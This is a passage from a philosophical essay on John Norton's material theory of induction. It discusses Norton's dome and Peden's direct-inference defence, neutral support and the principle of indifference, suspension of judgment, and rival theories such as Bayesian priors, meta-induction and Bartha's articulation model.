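His serious reply, in *Indeterministic Physical Systems*, depends on how sure the experimenter is of the physics. An experimenter who begins to doubt that Newton's laws fully describe the system will suspect that some further mechanism is at work and base the prediction on it. If that mechanism would release every mass after 16.8 seconds, the experimenter may expect 16.8 seconds next time. He thus rejects step 3, because the physics of the dome is no longer the only background.

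An experimenter who remains certain that the physics is complete has no warrant for any prediction. However many masses have left after 16.8 seconds, the agreement is a coincidence, and the experimenter should be as uncertain about the next mass as about the first. Here Norton denies step 6. He compares this experimenter with a gambler who sees a roulette wheel come up black twenty times running. The chance of this on a fair wheel is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, ignoring the green pockets. A gambler who is sure the wheel is fair should conclude that something very improbable has happened and still put the chance of black on the next spin at one half, but one who begins to suspect a faulty cheating device may reasonably expect another black.

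Denying step 6 is less drastic than it sounds, because it applies only to someone who is certain that nothing besides Newton's laws is involved, and no real scientist is ever certain of that. Our confidence that the next mass will slide after 16.8 seconds may come from a sensible suspicion that the description is incomplete.

Peden thinks the roulette comparison fails because the gambler has very informative background knowledge. The gambler knows that black has a probability of one half on each spin and that the spins are independent, and so has a positive reason to ignore the run of blacks. The physics of the dome contains no probabilities and does not imply that the trials are independent in this sense, so the experimenter has no comparable reason to ignore the run of 16.8s.

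The difference also affects Norton's advice to revise the physics. The gambler has reason to be suspicious because a fair wheel would rarely produce twenty blacks. But the physics of the dome does not make a long run of 16.8s less likely than a jumble of different times. Peden infers that the run is not evidence against the physics. Good scientists would look for a better theory, but they would have wanted one from the start, since the physics of the dome predicts so little.

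Peden is right about the physics taken alone, but an experimenter usually knows more than the physics. Equipment that repeats itself to a tenth of a second normally contains something that keeps time, and anyone who has worked with such equipment would look for a hidden clock. This is a local fact of the kind Norton's theory requires, though the thought experiment doesn't include it in the background. It is also much narrower than the assumption Norton once suggested to Dawid in correspondence, that regularities of this sort are governed by laws. Peden rejects that assumption as too vague and sweeping for a theory on which all induction is local.

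Norton can keep his verdict even if the roulette comparison fails, because his theory requires a fact that warrants an inference, not just the absence of a reason against it. Peden can therefore defend the prediction within that theory only by finding a fact that warrants it.

### Peden's thin warranting fact

Peden approaches this question by counting. If there will only ever be six trials, and the mass slides after 16.8 seconds in three of them, then nine of the 15 possible pairs of trials contain one trial with that result and one without. So 60% of the pairs have exactly the same mixture as the population. With larger populations and subsets, it is more useful to count the subsets whose mixture is close to the population's. When the subsets are large enough, nearly all of them are close.

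To connect this with the observed trials, Peden uses direct inference, an inference from the proportion of a population that has a property to a conclusion about one of its members. He argues that Norton already relies on it when he reasons from elements in general to bismuth, and that such an inference is good unless we know a defeater, a fact that cancels it. For example, learning that bismuth takes several forms, as sulfur does, would give us a defeater.

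The argument about the dome uses direct inference twice. In over 99% of the subsets of 20,000 trials, the proportion of trials that take 16.8 seconds is within one percentage point of the proportion in the whole population. The observed trials are a subset of that size, so we may infer that the same is true of them. All of them took 16.8 seconds, so at least 99% of all the trials there will ever be take 16.8 seconds. The next trial belongs to that population, so we may expect it to take 16.8 seconds. The fact about subsets warrants the induction, and Peden concludes that step 3 is false because the physics of the dome was not the only background available.

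We can check the figure of 99%. Suppose a proportion *p* of a very large population has the property. In subsets of *m* members, the proportion varies around *p* in a bell-shaped curve whose standard deviation, a measure of its spread, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). Nobody knows *p* in advance, so Peden assumes it is one half, which gives the widest spread. With 20,000 trials, the standard deviation is about 0.35 of a percentage point. A margin of one point is about 2.8 standard deviations, and 99.5% of the subsets lie within it.

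With Dawid's original hundred trials, the standard deviation is five percentage points. One point is a fifth of that, so the same formula puts about 16% of the subsets within one point of the population. The formula is only approximate for subsets this small, and an exact count, which includes every subset with 49, 50 or 51 trials of one kind, gives about 24%. Most subsets of a hundred therefore differ from the population by more than a point. But about 96% of them come within ten points, so a hundred trials that all took 16.8 seconds could still support the weaker claim that at least 90% of all trials take 16.8 seconds.

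The second use of direct inference, from the whole population to the next trial, depends on how many trials there will be. If there will be two million, and at least 99% of them take 16.8 seconds, then at least nearly 99% of the trials still to come must do so as well. But if there will be only 20,200, the 20,000 already run make up just over 99% of the total, so the claim about the population is true even if all 200 remaining trials turn out differently. The claim then gives no evidence about the next trial, although Peden's steps still apply. To use them, we would have to treat the next trial as a typical member of the population while knowing that it is one of the 200 not yet run.

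### What the defence assumes

Peden acknowledges most of the assumptions his argument needs. The population must be finite, because the calculation compares numbers of subsets. An experimenter can easily meet this condition by limiting the conclusion to, say, the trials of the next hundred years.

The experimenter must also describe the trials in suitable categories, or a version of Goodman's puzzle about green and grue arises. Call a trial "sixteenish" if it takes place before the year 2100 and the mass slides after 16.8 seconds, or if it takes place later and the mass slides after 40 seconds. All 20,000 trials so far have been sixteenish. The count of subsets is the same for this property as for sliding after 16.8 seconds, but it supports the prediction that masses will slide after 40 seconds from 2100 onwards. To avoid this, Peden assumes that scientists already know that ordinary categories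 such as seconds are fit for induction.

Peden's experimenter knows little about the dome but has plenty of ordinary scientific knowledge, which people presumably learned partly by induction. Peden's defence therefore does not answer a more radical worry of Kelly's, and he does not claim that it does. Kelly asks us to consider the moment just before anyone had learned anything by induction. Norton's maxim implies that the first inductive discovery would have required a warranting fact that somebody already knew. But people needed earlier inductions to discover all the warranting facts in Norton's examples, so Kelly does not see how the process could have started.

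Sampling bias is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a dishonest laboratory assistant recorded only the trials that took 16.8 seconds. Nearly all subsets of 20,000 would still resemble the population, but the recorded one might not. Peden requires only that the experimenter have no good reason to think the sampling was unfair. He defends this by pointing out that Norton does not require knowledge of fair sampling in the case of bismuth. Peden adds that the theory would survive even if Norton did require it, because Dawid never describes how the trials were sampled. The prediction would then lack a warrant and would seem reasonable only because we tacitly assume that the sampling was fair.

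Treating a sample as typical unless we learn otherwise is a default, however, and Norton objects to using probabilities by default. He could refuse on the same grounds to treat the 20,000 trials as typical until somebody has described how they were chosen. Chemists know why samples of an element such as bismuth share a melting point, but nobody knows anything comparable about trials on the dome. Peden's claim that a high proportion gives a reason to expect the property in any given member, unless something defeats it, also looks rather like a universal rule of induction. Peden replies that the rule supports no conclusion without contingent facts, such as the existence of a population with 20,000 members and of suitable categories for describing it. This is true, but many philosophers who believe in general rules would accept one with those conditions.

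The remaining gap is that Norton's theory has no account of defeaters. Suppose that all 20,000 trials took place in winter and the next will take place in summer. The theory offers no general way to tell whether the change of season cancels the inference, and Peden agrees that it is underdeveloped here. He had already argued in an earlier paper, *Direct Inference in the Material Theory of Induction*, that Norton should add a theory of direct inference to his own theory. Until someone does, the defence helps most where nobody has thought of a reason to doubt the sample.

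### How much the defence can do without trials

Peden's experimenter lacks the background knowledge that let Curie generalise from a few specks, and so needs an enormous number of trials.

As the number of trials falls, the fact that warrants the induction soon disappears. A single trial either takes 16.8 seconds or does not, so the proportion in a subset of one is always 0% or 100%. If half the population takes 16.8 seconds, every subset of one misses the true proportion by 50 percentage points. An experimenter with only one trial therefore has no fact of Peden's kind to use, and with no trials there is no sample to compare with the population. Nobody had set off a nuclear explosion before the test in New Mexico, so nobody could have worked out by counting subsets whether the feared chain reaction would happen.

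## Does a missing warrant call for suspended judgment?

When nobody can find a fact that would warrant an inference, the obvious response is to suspend judgment about its conclusion. Norton gave roughly this advice to an experimenter who is certain that the physics of the dome is complete. Whether the advice suits other cases depends on what is missing.

Suppose that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, an example that goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. We might be in any of three positions with regard to the claim that he comes from Ireland:

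- We have evidence against it, such as his French passport.
- Our evidence is neutral, because we know nothing about him except that he comes from one of the three countries.
- We have a possible clue, but do not know whether any fact warrants an inference from it. He carries an umbrella by a maker we have never heard of. If the maker sells only in Ireland, the umbrella is good evidence that he comes from there. If the maker sells all over Europe, it is no evidence at all.

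Neutral evidence is easy to mistake for evidence against a claim. In *Cosmic Confusions*, Norton (2010) distinguishes the two with a pair of imaginary theories in which Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, varies from one universe to another. In one theory, a random process fixes the constant when a universe begins, with known probabilities spread thinly over a wide range. The constant is then unlikely to fall within any particular narrow interval, so we have strong evidence that it lies outside. In the other theory, nothing indicates which values the constant takes, so we have no reason to think that it lies inside the interval and none to think that it lies outside.

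Neutral evidence also differs from evidence whose strength we don't know. If we know that our evidence about the man is neutral, we know that we need new evidence. On Norton's account, the umbrella may already be strong evidence without our realising it, and we would find out by writing to the maker. "There is no warrant" can therefore mean either that no fact warrants the inference or only that we don't know of one that does.

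### One degree of support for every open possibility

Norton worked out his account of neutral support in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008). He assumes that we can sometimes compare degrees of support, but not that they are numbers. He also assumes that a claim has at least as much support as any claim that entails it. "Ireland or Great Britain", for example, has at least as much support as "Ireland". When the evidence is completely neutral, there are only three degrees: the highest for claims the evidence entails, the lowest for claims it contradicts, and a single middle degree, which Norton calls *I*, for all other claims.

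Surprisingly, "Ireland or Great Britain" has no more support than "Ireland" alone. The argument assumes that completely neutral evidence cannot favour a claim over its negation, so "France" and "not France" have equal support. If the man comes from Ireland, he does not come from France, so "not France" has at least as much support as "Ireland", and therefore so does "France". The same reasoning with the countries exchanged shows that "Ireland" has at least as much support as "France", so the two are equal. Since "not France" here means "Ireland or Great Britain", the latter has the same support as each country alone.

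No assignment of probabilities can do this. If each country has probability *p*, any two together have probability 2*p*. For *p* and 2*p* to be equal, *p* must be zero, but then the three probabilities do not add up to one.

Norton defends the starting idea with a story about two code books. The code has a number for each of the 16 different claims we can make by combining "land" and "sea" with "and", "or" and "not". In one book the number 6 means "sea", and in the other it means "not sea". If we have no idea whether either claim is true, learning that we had opened the wrong book should not change how strongly we believe whatever 6 stands for.

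### A half or a third?

Many people would still try to express their ignorance about the man as a probability. The traditional rule for doing so is the principle of indifference, under which we give equal belief to outcomes if we have no grounds for preferring any of them. The result, however, depends on how we divide the possibilities. France gets a probability of one third if we count France, Ireland and Great Britain separately, but one half if we group Ireland and Great Britain as the British Isles.

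| Claim | Neutral support | Probability, dividing by country | Probability, dividing into France and the British Isles |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | *I* | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Ireland | *I* | 1/3 | not fixed |
| Great Britain | *I* | 1/3 | not fixed |
| Ireland or Great Britain | *I* | 2/3 | 1/2 |

To answer the possible objection that the division into countries is the natural one, Norton turns to an example from the mathematician Richard von Mises in which neither description has any advantage. A glass holds a mixture of wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water must then also lie between 1/2 and 2. If we spread our belief evenly over the ratio of water to wine, the probability that there is more water than wine is 2/3, because the stretch from 1 to 2 makes up two thirds of the range. If we spread it evenly over the ratio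 of wine to water, the probability that there is more wine is 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for more water. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns one description into the other, so anything we could say in favour of one applies equally to the other.

A distribution that weights each ratio *x* in proportion to 1/*x* solves the problem for the glass. It treats wine and water alike and makes the probability of more water exactly one half. But this solution fails when we know even less. Suppose we know only that some quantity *x* lies between 0 and 1. Then we also know only that *y* = 1 − *x* and *z* = 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²) lie between 0 and 1, and applying either formula twice returns *x*. If our ignorance about *x* is the same as our ignorance about *y*, half the probability must lie below 0.5. If it is the same as our ignorance about *z*, half must lie below about 0.293, where *x* and *z* are equal.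 If both hold, no probability is left for values between 0.293 and 0.5, although we had no reason to exclude them. Norton proves that two requirements of this kind together leave no probability anywhere between 0 and 1.

Textbooks usually blame the principle of indifference for such results. Norton thinks the principle is close to a platitude, since it requires only that differences in belief have reasons. He blames the assumption that a state of ignorance must be a probability distribution. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who did much to develop rules for choosing starting probabilities, dismissed "complete initial ignorance" as too vague to define a mathematical problem. Norton finds this circular, because the only sign of vagueness is that Jaynes's methods give no answer. His objection is fair, though Jaynes might still be right that we are seldom so ignorant. Anyone who knows that Great Britain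 has far more inhabitants than Ireland already has some reason to treat the two differently.

### The inductive disjunctive fallacy

Spreading probability over many possibilities causes a further problem. Suppose there are 1,001 possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and we have no evidence about any of them. If we give each a probability of 1/1,001, the probability that one of the last thousand is true is about 99.9%, so we have become almost certain without evidence that the first is false. Norton calls this the inductive disjunctive fallacy (a disjunction is a claim of the form "this or that or the other"). If the support for each possibility is neutral, so is the support for "one of the last thousand".

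Norton's clearest example comes from Peter van Inwagen, who asked why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen argued that only one possible world has nothing in it, while infinitely many have something in them. If each is equally likely to be actual, the probability that nothing exists is zero. He admitted that he was unhappy with the argument and wanted someone to tell him what was wrong with it. Norton answers that nothing we know warrants assigning equal probabilities to possible worlds, and that our evidence about which of them is actual was neutral from the start.

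Norton argues that the "doomsday argument" rests on a related mistake. Suppose we know only that some process has lasted 100 years so far. If we are equally likely to find ourselves in any year of its life, the probability of finding ourselves in this one is 1/200 if the process lasts 200 years and 1/2,000 if it lasts 2,000. The observation seems to favour the shorter life by ten to one. But the probabilities differ only because they have to add up to one over each lifetime. If we begin with neutral support, learning that the end comes after year 100 rules out the earlier dates but gives us no reason to prefer any of the later ones.

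The calculation with 1,001 possibilities would be correct if some fact warranted it. In *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?*, the philosopher Matthew McGrath considers someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000. The draw makes each ticket equally likely to win, so the probability that some other ticket will win is 9,999 in 10,000. The fallacy is to treat a list of possibilities as if it were a lottery. Someone who lists a hundred ways in which an untried device might fail and one way in which it might work has no reason yet to expect failure, because they could just as easily have listed one way to fail and a hundred ways to work.

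Real evidence usually lies between complete neutrality and a lottery. We might have slight evidence for some of the hundred ways of failing and none for the others. Norton concedes that he knows of no adequate way to represent the whole range from evidence against a claim to neutral evidence. We can therefore use his account to show that people are wrong to be 99.9% certain, but often not to work out how confident they should be.

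### From support to belief

Neutral support is a relation between evidence and claims, whereas suspended judgment is a state of mind. In 2008, Norton assumed that our degrees of belief match the degrees of support. Two years later, in a note to *Cosmic Confusions*, he regretted using "ignorance" for neutral support, because the word had mixed opinion with evidence. We therefore need an argument to get from a missing warrant to suspended judgment.

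The direct effect of a missing warrant is to remove an argument, not to refute its conclusion. Someone worried about the first atomic test might have argued that a single spark can set a whole coal mine alight, and someone else might have replied that the largest artillery shells had never set fire to the air. Both analogies fail because burning gas and exploding shells are chemical processes, while the fear concerned reactions between atomic nuclei. People tend to notice the missing warrant only in the argument they dislike, but rejecting either analogy does not show whether the test was safe or dangerous.

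A claim that loses one supporting argument may still have others. Whether to suspend judgment depends on all the evidence we have. In this case, the physics of nuclei was much better evidence than either analogy.

Norton's closest link between support and belief is his near-truism that we are justified in believing whatever our justified beliefs strongly support. This is only a sufficient condition for justified belief, so it leaves open whether a belief without such support can be justified.

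The principle also gives an odd result for the umbrella. Suppose the maker sells only in Ireland, but we have no idea of this. We are justified in believing that the man carries the umbrella, and on Norton's account the umbrella strongly supports the claim that he comes from Ireland. Read literally, the principle implies that we are justified in believing he comes from Ireland, even though we would be guessing. We can avoid this result by requiring that we also be justified in believing the warranting fact. Norton does not make this change. In his replies to critics, he leaves the justification of beliefs to other theories.

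Even in deduction, it is not always reasonable to believe what one's beliefs entail. *Logical principles of agnosticism* discusses cases like that of an author who believes every sentence in her long book but admits in the preface that it probably contains a mistake. Her sentences together entail that the book has no mistakes, yet it would be unreasonable for her to believe this.

A missing warrant calls for suspended judgment only if we add a principle that limits belief, such as David Hume's maxim that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. When the evidence is neutral, it is enough to add the idea Norton uses to defend the principle of indifference, that beliefs should not differ unless the reasons for them do. We then have no more reason to believe "France" than "not France", so we should take the same attitude to both. We cannot sensibly believe both, so we should believe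 neither. This argument does not cover the umbrella case, because the reasons may differ in a way we don't know about. There we need the stronger rule that our beliefs should follow only what we can recognise as evidence. Most people would accept this rule, but it is a rule about belief and not part of a theory of induction.

### What suspending judgment adds

Suspending judgment takes more than believing neither a claim nor its negation, because "even rocks and numbers have that property", as the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood remarked. Jane Friedman quotes him in *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), where she argues that suspending judgment is an attitude of its own. Poor evidence may show that we should not believe something, she points out, but it does not follow that we should also take up this attitude.

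She answers that people suspend judgment in order to inquire. In her view, suspending judgment about a question means treating it as open and wanting an answer, at least mildly. She finds a similar view in Sextus Empiricus, who recorded the ideas of the ancient Greek sceptics. Sextus wrote that other philosophers thought either that they had found the truth or that nobody could, while the sceptics were "still investigating".

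A person can suspend judgment without actively investigating. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, compares it to curiosity, which a person can feel for a lifetime without acting on it. Suspending judgment puts a question on a list of things to find out. The archaeologist Christopher Donnan did this with the marks on the Moche pots when he proposed the potters' practice as a possible explanation to test later. A bored tourist who sees the same pots in a museum also has no belief about what the marks were for, but has not suspended judgment.

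Friedman also holds that we suspend judgment about questions, not propositions. We suspend judgment about *whether* it will rain, never *that* it will rain. Someone can suspend judgment about what the earth's core is made of without being able to list the possible answers or even having heard of all the substances involved. Suspended judgment is especially suitable where facts are scarce, because it only requires us to understand the question. To assign probabilities, we also have to divide up the possibilities, and how we divide them can determine the result.

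Not everyone accepts the link with inquiry. McGrath describes someone who has to judge whether an employee should be fired and expects better evidence next week. They make themselves stop wondering about it because they fear deciding too soon. McGrath thinks they are still suspending judgment, but Friedman replies that a person who has lost all interest in the answer merely lacks a belief, as they did before the question came up. Raleigh (2021) objects in *Suspending is believing* that theories like Friedman's struggle to explain how evidence can make suspending judgment more or less rational. Friedman can explain the case where we know the answer, since it then makes no sense to keep the question open, but it is less clear what she should say about someone whose evidence is fairly good but not conclusive.

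If Friedman is right, a missing warrant does not by itself call for suspended judgment. It gives us a reason not to believe the conclusion because of that argument, but the reason to suspend judgment comes from our interest in the answer. If Raleigh is right, the state of the evidence may be enough reason to suspend judgment. Either way, the material theory can help someone who suspends judgment, because it identifies the fact they should look for, which in the umbrella example is where the maker sells.

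### Would suspension spread to everything?

Suspending judgment whenever a warrant is missing might leave us with hardly any beliefs. We can ask what supports each warranting fact, then what supports that, and few people could keep answering for long. Sextus's sceptics ended up suspending judgment about everything.

Norton (2014), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, separates doubts about induction in general from doubts about particular inductions. It is respectable for philosophers to doubt whether anything justifies induction, but it would be "pointlessly quarrelsome" to doubt that the planets orbit the sun or that microbes carry disease. In such cases scientists know the facts that warrant the induction. Norton holds that the support for those facts does not form a hierarchy, so it need not have a lowest level where support runs out.

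One of Norton's examples shows how a single fact can end the need to suspend judgment. He asks what number comes after 1, 3, 5, 7. Without any context, he says, no inductive logic can help us. If the numbers come from the right-hand pages of a book, the next is 9. If they are the first decimal digits of 359/2,645, the next is 2. They are also the relative distances that a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time, as Galileo found. His experiments suggested that these ratios stay the same whatever unit of time we choose. Given that fact, the total distance must be proportional to some power of the time, *t*ᵖ. The distance covered in the second interval is then 2ᵖ − 1 times the distance covered in the first. Galileo's ratio was 3, so *p* is 2, and the first two numbers are enough to fix all the rest, including the next, which is 5² − 4², or 9.

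This reply works well for established sciences. In a young field with few known warranting facts, we will have to suspend judgment on many questions, and perhaps we should, since such a field has few settled results. But we would have to suspend judgment absurdly often if we could believe only what we could defend by naming its warrant. People who expect bread to nourish them know a good deal about what bread is made of and what happens when people eat it. They need to know these facts, but they don't need to have a theory of induction or to have thought of the facts as warranting an inference.

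### Can suspending judgment help with a decision?

The other worry, that suspending judgment does not tell anyone what to do, is only partly true. Suppose we can choose between two free tickets for the same prize. The first wins if the man comes from Ireland, and the second wins if he comes from Ireland or Great Britain. The two claims have equal neutral support, but we should take the second ticket. We can decide this without knowing how likely he is to come from either place, because the second ticket wins whenever the first does and also if he comes from Great Britain.

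Now suppose the choice is between a ticket for France and a ticket for the British Isles. Neither is at least as good as the other in every case, and neutral support gives us no reason to prefer one. The British Isles ticket may look better, but only because we divide the possibilities by country and it covers two.

Most difficult decisions are more like the choice between France and the British Isles. Cancelling the atomic test would have gained nothing if the feared chain reaction was impossible, but going ahead could have been a catastrophe if it was possible. Suspending judgment about the danger does not settle which risk to take. A defender of suspension can reply that people often guard against outcomes they do not believe will happen, as when they fasten a seat belt. This is a good answer to the charge that suspending judgment makes action impossible, but it does not explain how to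 choose. On Friedman's account, suspending judgment is most useful to someone who still has time to look for the missing fact before deciding.

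## Would a universal theory of induction do better with the same few facts?

The objection from scarce facts counts against a localist theory of induction only if some other theory gives better guidance to a person who knows just as little. Critics of localism want a theory that does more than tell such a person to suspend judgment. We can test whether any rival does better by applying it to the same few facts, or to none, and comparing the results.

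### Bayesian probabilities and the black bird

A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a prior probability, its probability before the new evidence, and revises it by a fixed rule. This works very well when known facts supply the prior. In *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, Reiss (2019) describes a patient who tests positive for a disease. The test detects 95% of cases and gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people, and 15% of patients like this one have the disease. Of 10,000 such patients, 1,425 will be ill and test positive, and 85 will be healthy and test positive. This patient therefore has a 1,425/1,510, or about 94%, probability of being ill. If only one such patient in a thousand had the disease, the probability after a positive test would be below 9%.

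Reiss contrasts this with finding a black bird of an unknown kind on an island. Before the sighting, the probability that all birds of this kind are black was one half if we count black and not black as the possibilities, one sixth if we count six main colours, and less if we divide the spectrum more finely. Applying the principle of indifference to France and the British Isles raised the same difficulty.

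The probability that the next bird is black shows how far evidence can correct the problem. Suppose we distinguish *k* colours and begin by treating every possible mixture of them in the population as equally probable. After *n* birds, all of them black, the probability that the next is black is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k*). For two colours, this is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. The prior for the proportion of black birds is uniform for two colours and Beta(1, 99) for a hundred.

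| Birds seen so far, all black | Next bird black, 2 colours | Next bird black, 6 colours | Next bird black, 100 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.505 |
| 20,000 | 0.99995 | 0.99975 | 0.995 |

After 20,000 black birds, the choice of prior hardly matters. After 100, an ornithologist whose prior allowed for two colours is nearly certain that the next bird will be black, while one whose prior allowed for a hundred gives it a probability of about one half, and both have calculated correctly. Before any birds have been observed, the prediction depends only on the prior.

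Bayesians often reply that the choice of prior stops mattering once there is enough evidence. Reiss answers that scientists seldom repeat observations just to make probabilities converge. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) adds that for any finite amount of evidence, some prior would outweigh it. For example, an ornithologist who distinguished a million shades would still give black a probability of only 2% after seeing 20,000 black birds.

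Under some priors, past observations never change our predictions. Schurz takes an example from Rudolf Carnap, a pioneer of inductive logic, in which every possible sequence of observations is equally probable. For three birds there are eight sequences of "black" and "not black". If the first two birds are black, two of these sequences remain, one with a black third bird and one without, so the probability that the third is black is still one half. The probability for the next bird would be one half even after a million black birds. Making all sequences equally probable seems as fair as making all mixtures equally probable, but only the second prior lets us learn from experience.

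Ornithologists would do better to find out what the bird is related to. In some kinds of bird both sexes are black, while in the common European blackbird only the males are. A Bayesian can use information about the bird's relatives as readily as a localist can, and will get a much better prior from it. Without that information, the Bayesian still has a definite number to act on, but counting colours differently would have changed it from 0.50 to 0.01.

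### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some Bayesians use a set of priors instead of choosing one, and report the range of answers. With the three priors in the table, the probability that the next bird is black ranges from 0.01 to 0.50 at the start, from 0.505 to 0.99 after 100 black birds, and from 0.995 upwards after 20,000. The width of the range shows how much the answer still depends on the prior. After 100 black birds, a bet on black at even odds is favourable under all three priors, so we can decide to take it without choosing between them.

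But someone still has to decide which priors belong in the set. The cautious choice is to admit them all, including those that strongly favour black and those that strongly favour other colours. The range of probabilities then runs from 0 to 1 before the first bird, and still does after 20,000, because however many birds are observed, the set contains priors extreme enough to keep the probability near either end.

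For the evidence to narrow the range, we have to limit the weight of each prior. One method gives each prior the weight of two imaginary birds of any colour. After *n* black birds, the range is from *n*/(*n* + 2) to 1, which is 1/3 to 1 after one bird and 0.98 to 1 after a hundred. If we use a hundred imaginary birds instead, the range after a hundred real ones is still 0.5 to 1. To know which weight is suitable, we would need facts about how much birds of one kind vary.

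A range from 0 to 1 accurately represents having no evidence, but it gives no more help than Norton's neutral support. If we know only that the man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, both "Ireland" and "Ireland or Great Britain" get the full range. We still can't choose between a ticket for France and a ticket for the British Isles.

### Simple rules as defaults

Some general rules of induction do not use probabilities. The oldest are schemas, patterns of argument with blanks to fill in, such as "all observed F's have been G, so the next F will be G". These have many exceptions, and philosophers have usually responded by adding conditions. In *What Powers Inductive Inference?*, a chapter of his 2021 book, Norton argues that nobody has yet stated a general schema that is both clear and free of exceptions. He thinks each added condition lengthens the schema and narrows its scope,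 until the background facts alone support the inference.

Baker (2020), in *Schemas for induction*, suggests leaving the schemas as they are, because they can be useful even if they have exceptions. As Norton describes the proposal, we may rely on a schema by default until we find a reason not to. An ornithologist who has seen one black bird of the new kind may then expect the next to be black. Norton's own theory fails to give this kind of guidance about what to believe now.

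Norton objects that a default is sensible only if it is usually right, as it is when we expect lightning to strike the tallest object around. The schema, he argues, would almost always fail if we filled in its blanks freely. Almost none of the properties of Curie's specks belonged to all radium chloride; being in Paris, for example, did not. He also objects that we have no general reason to trust the schema. The step from "all F's are G" to "some F's are G" is safe because of what "all" and "some" mean, but their meanings do not support the step from "some" to "all", which succeeds only where the facts happen to support it.

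The Curie example does not quite fit Baker's schema, which is about the next case rather than all cases. The next speck of radium chloride that Curie examined was very probably in Paris too. But plenty of inferences about the next case fail too. Every bird anyone has seen so far was seen before this moment, and the next one will not be. Norton's phrase "almost always" is also hard to make precise, since it seems to require counting all the ways to fill in the schema's blanks, and he has warned others against drawing conclusions from such counts. His objection does not need the phrase, because people who use the schema well choose kinds and properties that they already have some reason to think go together.

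Defaults can also conflict. Suppose the ornithologist has seen one bird of the new kind, which was black, and forty other small birds on the island, all brown. One default implies that the next bird of the new kind will be black, since all observed birds of that kind have been, while another implies that it will be brown, since nearly all observed small birds on the island have been. Most people would expect a black bird, relying on the fact that a bird's colour depends more on its species than on where it lives.

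### Learning from the record of other methods

Schurz's own proposal, meta-induction, applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events. He accepts that no method is sure to succeed, because the world might be one in which they all fail. But he aims to show that meta-induction will do as well in the long run as the best available method, whatever the world is like.

Suppose that ten forecasters each state the probability of rain every day. Each forecast earns a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for forecasts closer to the truth. A meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of the forecasts. If a forecaster's total score so far is *S*, the weight is proportional to e^(η*S*), where η = √(8 ln *m*/(*n* + 1)) for *m* forecasters after *n* days. If the best forecaster has 9 points after ten days and the others have 5 each, then η is about 1.294. The best forecaster therefore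 gets e^(1.294 × 4), or about 177, times as much weight as each of the others, which is 95% of the total.

Schurz proves that the meta-inductivist's average score never falls behind that of the best forecaster by more than

1.77 × √(ln *m*/*n*).

With ten forecasters, the largest possible gap is 0.27 after 100 days, 0.085 after 1,000 and 0.027 after 10,000. These limits hold for any weather, even if some of the forecasters are trying to mislead. The result requires no background fact about the weather, and the material theory offers nothing similar.

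But the guarantee is weak at first. Average scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1. For the first seven days the formula gives a limit above 1, which rules nothing out, and after ten days it still allows a gap of 0.85. Before the first day all the forecasters have the same score, and the meta-inductivist simply averages their forecasts. That average depends on which forecasters are in the pool. Adding five who always predict rain would raise it, much as adding colours lowered the probability of a black bird.

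Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, applies this to Curie's inference about radium chloride. On the material theory, the inference was good from the start because of the fact about crystals. Meta-induction would not have picked it out, because the inference had no record of greater success than other methods. A defender could reply that mineralogists had long inferred the crystal form of a whole substance from one sample, with good results. But to apply that record to radium chloride, we have to put it in the same series as salt and quartz, and the fact about crystals is our reason for doing so. Schurz's guarantee also concerns the average over a whole series, so it allows a bad failure in any single case.

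Bakshi points out that rival methods with the same record always exist whose future predictions will differ. One method might predict that every bird of the new kind will be black, and another that they will be black until 2100 and blue afterwards. Both have the same score so far, so they get the same weight. In a pool with just these two methods, the meta-inductivist would assign a probability of one half to the first bird after 2100 being black.

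Schurz and Thorn (2020), in *The material theory of object-induction and the universal optimality of meta-induction*, present the two theories as complementary. They think meta-induction can free the material theory from a circle or regress of justification, while the material theory supplies the details of particular domains that meta-induction leaves out. Norton denies that his theory needs this help, since he thinks the regress does not arise in real science. Bakshi denies that the theories fit together, partly because the material theory is "memoryless", meaning that past success does not make an inference good. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because on Norton's theory a good record can still be evidence for the fact that warrants an inference, as a century of measurements on crystals was.

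Another objection, from Sterkenburg, is that meta-induction supports relying on a successful method for now, but not for the indefinite future. Schurz has since extended his argument from the next event to later ones, but he concedes that laws meant to hold forever need further principles.

### Bartha's two tests

Bartha, who complained that Norton's theory gives too little help with analogies, has his own method, the articulation model. He uses it to judge whether a conclusion is a serious possibility worth investigating, rather than to measure how probable it is.

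The user starts with the system they understand better, called the source, and works out which of its features are essential to the result they hope to carry over. Bartha calls these the critical factors. The user then looks for counterparts in the less familiar system, the target, and applies two tests:

- At least one critical factor has a counterpart that the target is known to have.
- No critical factor has a counterpart that the target is known to lack.

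One of his examples starts from the fact that, of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube likewise have the largest volume of all rectangular boxes with the same total edge length? To find the critical factors, we need a proof of the result for rectangles. If the sides are *x* and *y*, a fixed perimeter means that *x* + *y* is some constant *c*, so the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). By calculus, the area is largest where its rate of change, *c* − 2*x*, is zero, which makes *x* and *y* both equal to *c*/2.

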